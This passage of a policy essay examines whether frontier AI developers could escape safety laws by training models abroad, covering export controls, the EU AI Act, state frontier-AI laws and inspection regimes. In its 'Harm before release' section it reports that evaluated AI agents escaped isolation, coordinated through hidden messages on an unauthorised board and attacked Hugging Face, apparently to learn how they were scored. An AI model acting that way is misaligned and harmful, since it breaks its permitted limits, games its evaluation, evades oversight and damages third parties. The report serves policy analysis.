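The offshore training was leakage because it gave Chinese developers the computing power that the American controls were meant to deny them. The United States eventually tightened its rule, but it had earlier abandoned another that might have closed the gap 18 months sooner.

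### Manus moves to Singapore

The November rule requires suppliers to check who owns or controls a data centre's customers. This is meant to stop Chinese companies from escaping regulation through restructurings and spin-offs. Manus had already shown that an AI company could quickly change its headquarters.

Butterfly Effect, a company that started in China, released Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as building a website or screening job applications. The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company that spring, and the US Treasury asked whether the deal fell under its new limits on American investment in Chinese AI. In mid-2025 Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China.

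Manus most likely moved to Singapore because a Singaporean company could more easily get American funding and customers. It also relied partly on other developers' models, including Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. Because Manus was mainly a product built on existing models, its move is weak evidence of where a company would train a frontier model.

In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. The following month China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. The authorities then barred the founders from leaving China, and on 27 April 2026 the government prohibited the sale and told the parties to undo it.

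Although China had little claim on paper to a Singaporean company that was selling itself to an American one, the founders were Chinese citizens and the company had developed its product in China. Moving its headquarters did not remove those ties. Under American tax law before 2004, by contrast, a company could become foreign by changing its place of incorporation.

China's most forceful measure, a travel ban, depended on the founders still being in the country. The next founder planning such a move therefore has a reason to leave earlier and stay away. China also acted after the buyer had announced the deal, and a buyer can return shares more easily than the knowledge its engineers have gained.

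### American models and data centres

The United States has also restricted who may use American models. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. American export law already used nationality in a similar way. Latham & Watkins explain that if a California company shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India. A restriction based on the user's nationality doesn't depend on where the developer trained the model, so moving training abroad would not by itself avoid it.

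American companies can still build data centres abroad fairly easily. The November rule exempts them from the new licences for the five countries. It also formally removes a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, the numbers a model learns in training. The government had never enforced this control because it was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. A Malaysian company now needs American permission to install chips in Johor that an American company could install after its supplier files a report.

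President Trump threatened in November 2026 to tax American companies' data centres abroad. Such a tax would raise M, the yearly cost of moving, both for a company that wanted cheap electricity or faster service for Asian customers and for one that wanted to avoid an American safety law. But a new tax would normally need an act of Congress, and a company planning a data centre that will run for 15 years may not change its plans because of a threat.

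### OpenAI's threat to leave the EU

OpenAI came closer to threatening a move over a safety rule. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act the EU was drafting, but would "cease operating" there if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the company opened an office in Dublin that year.

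Altman was talking about withdrawing a product from Europe. OpenAI already trained its models in the United States, so it had no European training to move. If it had left, it would certainly have lost V, the value of its European business, so the threat was hard to believe unless complying would have cost even more.

The threat may still have helped OpenAI in negotiations. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials for a lighter law and that some of the changes it wanted had appeared in the draft. But much of that lobbying was in 2022, before Altman spoke, and other technology companies wanted similar changes. The EU adopted the act in 2024 with obligations for developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI kept selling its products there.

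## Whether the same hooks would hold for frontier AI training

Nobody has shown that a developer trained a frontier model abroad to escape a safety rule, so this section uses a hypothetical case. Suppose Congress requires an outside safety review, which can take months, before anyone starts a very large training run in the United States. Such a law is conceivable, since The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, with lawmakers pushing for tighter AI regulation. Suppose also that a San Francisco developer with annual revenue of $40 billion decides to train its next model in the Gulf and sell it in America and Europe as before.

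### What the developer would have to move

The developer mainly needs chips and electricity in the host state. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a one-gigawatt site can run 500,000 of them. Stargate UAE, a cluster planned for Abu Dhabi, would have that capacity, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, according to The National.

Bitcoin miners left China with their machines, but the developer would more likely leave its American chips where they were and order new ones for a site abroad that already had power. It would still need American permission to export the new chips, a supply hook the miners never faced.

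Most of the developer's staff could stay in San Francisco. Chinese engineers already run training jobs in Malaysia from Hangzhou, and its engineers could do the same from California. That lowers M, the cost of moving, because nobody has to persuade a research team to emigrate. But staff who stay remain subject to the home state's law. Until 2008 a biologist in Bonn risked prosecution for planning an experiment in Edinburgh, and Congress could write a similar rule for anyone who directs a large training run abroad from the United States.

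A developer that moved training abroad could also keep its funding, because the money comes from investors and customers. The government therefore has no research grant to withhold, just as it had none to withhold from the herpes vaccine trial on St Kitts.

A developer that trains a model abroad has to bring it back. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second and doesn't go through customs. But unlike a Bitcoin miner, the developer has to put its name on the model to sell it, so a regulator knows whom to ask about the training.

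The company, its customers and nearly all its employees therefore remain in the United States. Whether the company escapes the law depends on how Congress words it.

### What triggers the existing laws

The hypothetical law applies to training in the United States, so a run in Abu Dhabi escapes it. Existing AI safety laws mostly depend on things other than where training happens. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems.

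Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. All these duties still apply if the developer moves the training abroad. The act also created the role of authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU who acts for the developer, so European officials can deal with someone in their own territory. The law firm Freshfields explains that the representative must cooperate with the authorities.

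Recital 106 of the EU AI Act covers training done outside the EU, but only for copyright. It says that anyone selling a general-purpose model in the EU should have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including authors' refusals to let developers use their work, wherever the model was trained. Recitals explain a law but don't impose duties, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU can regulate copying that was legal where it happened.

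Three American states have passed similar laws. California's applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main provisions, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), don't require the training to take place in California. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds but covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model trained in Abu Dhabi and sold to customers in Brooklyn is covered. If an engineer in Manhattan worked on the training, the model might count as partly developed in New York even before its release, though no court has decided this.

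In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in Illinois unless they have registered.

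| Law | What it covers | Duties that survive if only the training moves | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models placed on the EU market | Assessing and reducing serious risks, reporting incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers that have trained or begun training a model above the threshold | Publishing a safety framework, reporting on internal use, reporting incidents within 15 days | $1 million |
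| New York RAISE Act | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | As in California, but reporting incidents within 72 hours and registering | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above the threshold | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

(The California figure comes from BillTrack50 (2025), a site that tracks legislation, and the Illinois row follows the senate's text.)

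If the developer also moved its headquarters but kept selling in all these places, most of the duties would still apply. If it stopped selling there as well, California's law might still cover it, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff, customers or bank account in the United States.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York's narrower wording could protect the act from a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits states' power to interfere with interstate trade. California's SB 53 has no such wording. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. But that law dealt with meat sold in California, while SB 53 also covers a developer's internal use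 of a model it hasn't sold.

Lawyers disagree on whether the states have created one standard or several. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together are a national standard in practice, because developers will want to sell in those states. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. According to Capitol News Illinois, lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 40% of the American AI market but only about 20% of the population. Few developers would give up that much revenue to avoid publishing a safety framework.

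Josephson estimated only about a 20% chance that a Californian rule based on training compute would spread to other markets. He saw little public demand for such a rule and thought a developer could sell California an earlier, less-trained version of a model. Two more states have since adopted the same kind of threshold, which weakens his first reason. But he had in mind a law requiring particular safety features, and these laws mostly require disclosure. Complying costs so little that developers have almost no reason to move, so these laws don't show what would happen under a stricter one.

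### What a fine can pay for

Article 101 of the EU act lets the European Commission fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For the developer in San Francisco, that is

0.03 × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

Suppose complying with the act costs $200 million a year. If the developer cares only about the fine, it should comply whenever it puts the yearly chance of the maximum $1.2 billion fine above one in six. If complying also delays a model, at a cost of $2 billion, the developer would lose less money by breaking the act, even if it were sure to be fined.

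The threat of losing the market is stronger. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer earns a fifth of its turnover in Europe, it could lose $8 billion a year in sales.

Because the fine depends on worldwide turnover, the developer can't reduce it by moving its earnings out of Europe. But a developer with a small European business might leave Europe rather than risk the fine. If its European sales were only $400 million a year, one maximum fine would equal three years of those sales.

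The state penalties are tiny by comparison. In New York, a developer's fines would exceed $200 million only if it committed 67 violations after its first, each fined at the maximum. Under the Illinois senate's text, the penalty for operating without registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus unpaid fees. The registration requirement is formally a market-access hook, but a large developer could afford to ignore it. The developer would probably worry more about its reputation, or about the stricter law that might follow.

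### Cosmetics tested on animals

The EU has already used a condition of sale to influence how companies test their products abroad. It banned animal testing of cosmetics on its own territory in stages, and since March 2013 it has fully banned the sale of cosmetics whose makers used new animal tests to meet EU rules. Without the sales ban, a company could have moved its animal testing abroad and still sold the products in the EU.

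Several companies had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU so that they could sell products in China and Japan. A trade federation asked a British court whether those ingredients could still be used in cosmetics sold in Britain, and the court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. In September 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that the ban could apply, wherever the tests were done, if a company relied on the results to show that a product was safe enough to sell in the EU.

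The cosmetics case suggests that the EU could bar an AI model from its market if the developer hadn't taken agreed precautions during training, whether the training took place in Texas or Abu Dhabi. The AI Act contains no general rule of this kind.

The ruling also let companies sell an ingredient in Europe after testing it on animals for China, as long as they could prove its safety for Europe without the animal data. The sales ban removed one reason to run the tests but did not stop them. An AI developer could likewise carry out a dangerous experiment abroad and then show European officials a separate set of careful tests on the model it planned to sell.

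Customers can't help enforce such a rule, because nobody can tell from using a chatbot how securely its developer kept it during testing. Officials would have to rely on the developer's records or send inspectors.

### Harm before release

A condition of sale takes effect only when a company wants to sell something, but an AI model can do damage before then. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported the next month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended.

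If the agents had been running an unreleased model in Abu Dhabi, the EU could later have refused to let OpenAI sell that model, but this would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The attack also shows that AI can cause harm at a greater distance than the factories that moved abroad. Lead from a Mexican recycling plant mainly harms people nearby, while an AI agent in the Gulf can attack a company in New York over the internet. A home state that lets training move abroad may still face much of the risk but no longer be able to observe the training.

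The EU act largely excludes this stage. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, but a developer in that position could argue that it had planned a closed test, so the real-world exception didn't apply. A developer that intends to sell in Europe still has to test the model for serious risks, so the act influences work before release, but mostly through evidence the developer supplies later.

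The state laws cover more of this period. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But a serious incident can fall outside the reporting rules. Under the Californian and New York definitions, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A cyberattack generally has to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face might meet that last definition because of the hidden messages, but a developer could dispute this.

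A developer can also profit from a model without selling access to it, by using it to write software, trade shares or help design its successor, and selling only the results. One of the EU act's recitals excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could keep its most dangerous model in this category for a long time, much as a drug company can test a drug abroad, abandon it and never send the FDA anything.

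Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the EU can't undo the release by excluding the developer, because copies will already be on computers around the world. The act's open-source exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models that pose serious risks on a large scale, so publishing one without the required safety work would still be illegal. But a foreign developer that gives its model away may have no European revenue to lose and no European office to search. It would be like a shipowner who no longer cares about entering European ports because the ship is on its final voyage to the scrapyard.

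### Whether the United States would let a developer leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, makes the most detailed case that an American developer couldn't escape this way. Redwood considers a company that wants to free itself from the American government altogether. Such a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and technology abroad, and Redwood argues that the president could block the move without new legislation.

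Existing export controls count moving one's own equipment abroad as an export, so the president could use them to bar the company from shipping its chips. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, he could also freeze assets and block transactions with a foreign interest after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. People who broke these rules could go to prison. American banks, cloud companies and shippers would have to refuse to help.

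The company couldn't leave secretly either. Chip smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, and a frontier developer would need to move millions. If it left its chips behind, it would have to buy new ones from suppliers that depend on American equipment and software. Moving would also cut it off from American banks and from any foreign bank that does business in the United States. Redwood Research concludes that developers can't credibly threaten to leave when they argue against regulation.

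The government's record on company moves partly supports this. Pfizer dropped its plan to move its tax residence to Ireland as soon as the Treasury changed a tax rule. A frontier AI company's move would matter far more to national security officials than Pfizer's did.

The legal case is weaker for model weights than for chips. The emergency law exempts information and informational materials, which helped TikTok persuade a federal judge to block restrictions on its app in 2020. A developer could argue that weights are information too, and no court has settled the question. Courts have also ruled against the tariffs that President Trump imposed under the emergency law. Redwood replies that those were taxes, whereas blocking a departure would be an outright restriction. Even if a company kept its weights, it would find it hard to train the next model without its chips and bank accounts.

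But a government that can stop a company from leaving may still choose not to enforce safety rules. Redwood Research bases its prediction mostly on Washington's wish to keep its lead in AI. An administration with that aim might block a departure and then weaken the safety law that prompted it, since both steps would help the company keep its lead. The Justice Department paused most foreign bribery cases in 2025 in the name of competitiveness, although the companies had nowhere to move to. A developer that cannot leave can still argue against regulation by saying that the law will let Chinese rivals overtake it.

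Redwood's case also concerns a company that leaves, whereas the developer in San Francisco only wants to train abroad. Redwood expects moving staff and data centres out gradually to provoke a backlash too. So far the signs of such a backlash are mixed. Redwood cites a Biden-era rule, since withdrawn, that made companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The president has threatened to tax American data centres abroad, but the November 2026 chip rule is less strict on American companies' foreign sites than on their competitors' sites. American companies are also helping to build the Abu Dhabi cluster.

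A defender of Redwood's view could reply that training abroad gives the developer little freedom as long as the company stays American. Congress could still regulate it by nationality, and officials could attach safety conditions to the export licences for its chips. This is right about the government's powers, so the hypothetical developer escapes mainly because the law is badly worded. Congress could fix that by covering every large training run that an American company controls, but it would then have to find out what the company was doing in Abu Dhabi.

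### What inspecting a foreign training site would require

American officials can't enter a building in Abu Dhabi without the host government's consent. The developer could agree to inspections as a condition of selling the model at home, as drug companies do when they want the FDA to accept a foreign trial. But a local partner may own the site, and its government may not want foreign inspectors near other customers' data. The United States could make access to the site a condition of exporting chips to it, since the site will need replacements and newer chips later.

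Frontier training sites should be fairly easy to find, because a one-gigawatt data centre is a huge building with its own power supply, and only a few companies can afford one. An AI inspectorate might also be able to visit every site. The FDA inspected fewer than 1% of the foreign trial sites behind one year's drug approvals, but there were thousands of them.

The visits would have to come at the right time. Suppose the site has 500,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each capable of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. The time needed to reach the state laws' threshold is

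10²⁶ ÷ (500,000 × 0.4 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 111,000 seconds

or about 31 hours. A frontier run would usually go far beyond the threshold and last for weeks or months, but an inspector who came once a year could still miss all of it. Inspectors would need to stay at the site or receive records from it continuously.

They would also need a way to check those records. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model's weights during training, and inspectors would later repeat a short stretch of the run to see whether the result matched. If the inspectors knew about all the developer's chips, this could show that the developer had described its training honestly, but not that the model was safe. To prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, someone would also have to check, before the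 tests began, that the agents had no route to the internet.

Illinois's audit requirement may partly substitute for government inspectors. From 2028 large developers must pay an independent auditor each year, and the senate's text entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Because the duty falls on the developer, it could apply to records of a training run in Abu Dhabi. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the act and its own safety framework. The developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, and the audit provisions don't expressly mention visiting a data centre.

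Governments could share the work, as port inspectors do with ships. Lancieri expects groups of countries with similar interests to face pressure to harmonise their AI rules, but expects their competing interests to get in the way. In November 2026 the UAE and eight other American partners pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology, according to The National. Chiara Spina, a professor at the business school Insead, told the newspaper that the UAE could compete by building data centres that prove extremely safe. If American customers and chip suppliers insisted on inspections, the UAE would have a commercial reason to allow them.
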